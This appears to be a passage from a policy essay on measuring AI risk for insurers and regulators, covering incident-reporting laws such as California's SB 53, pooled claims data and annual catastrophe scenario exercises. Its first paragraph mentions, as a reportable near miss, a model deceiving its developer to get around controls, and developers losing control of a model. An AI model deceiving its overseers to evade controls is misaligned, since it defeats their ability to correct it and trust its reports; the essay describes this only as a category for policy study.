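New laws will produce some reports, mainly about severe harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers near misses in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition, after an earlier version of the act had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion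 in damage.

The EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), required developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse the root cause, which is the kind of detail that precursor analysis needs.

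The official may learn something from these reports, but the accountants' insurer will learn little. Ordinary mistakes on tax returns fall below the thresholds, and Trout and colleagues point out that much of the EU data will go only to regulators.

The proposed database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology could cover smaller events. CSIS wants it to have two tracks, and Trout and colleagues suggest letting individual employees, as well as companies, report anonymously. They doubt that developers would volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and note that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. That seems right for severe incidents, but companies can't report near misses they chose not to look for.

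Insurers could also pool their claims. This would be particularly useful for AI, where old data is unreliable, because it would let them learn from more clients at once. If a capability-based estimate carries as much weight as one year of a single insurer's claims, that insurer's latest year gets a credibility factor of 1/2. Ten similar insurers pooling their claims would have ten times as much data for that year, which raises the factor to 10/11. The gain is smaller if their clients all use the same model, because one fault could then cause many of the claims.

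Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent for pooling data on losses. American malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims data after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used it to develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths fell from one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people credit the project with much of the decline. But this took about two decades, and the human body did not change during that time, whereas AI capabilities are growing. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Antitrust law doesn't stop American insurers from pooling claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes its own data will give it an edge. There is also not yet much data to pool on AI agents. Xu and colleagues had to test their pricing method partly on simulated losses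 because no history of closed claims existed, although real claims could later replace their assumed costs.

AI providers already hold much of the missing information about use. Their records show how often a client calls a model, which version it uses, what tools its agents operate and how often safeguards block a request. With the client's permission, an insurer could use these records much as car insurers use devices that record how far and how carefully someone drives. It could divide claims by the number of calls to get a claim rate, and use blocked requests as a rough indicator of near misses. AIUC's finding that incidents per use had fallen relied on much cruder public figures, such as total tokens. The insurer could also see partway through a policy year that a client had moved from a small trial to everyday operation, before any claims arrived.

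### Rehearsing a catastrophe

None of these sources can show what the first AI catastrophe would cost. For terrorism, the US Treasury publishes a detailed scenario of an imaginary attack each year as part of a "data call" to insurers (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Insurers estimate their total losses and how these would be shared with the government, which pays most of the losses above a certain level. Insurers have had to take part since 2017 unless they have less than $10 million in relevant premiums, and at least 90% of those asked respond.

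In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The scenario gives the coordinates of the crash so that each insurer can look up which of its clients are nearby. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

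Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. Insurers would learn how many of their clients depend on the same model, and the official would have a better estimate of the possible loss when deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. Repeating the exercise each year would also show whether the possible loss was growing as more companies came to rely on AI.

The exercise does not produce a probability. A $200 billion scenario adds $2 billion a year to expected losses if it happens once in 100 years, but only $20 million if it happens once in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. That would be true if insurers had to judge how likely each scenario was, but the data call only requires them to estimate its cost. The official would still need a risk model, capability tests and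 near misses to estimate the likelihood.

Each scenario also covers only one chain of events, whereas an AI failure might spread in ways the scenario's designers hadn't imagined. Insurers also estimate only what they and the government would have to pay, which can be far less than the damage. If most policies exclude AI by the time of the first exercise, insurers could correctly report small losses from a scenario that would bankrupt thousands of their clients.
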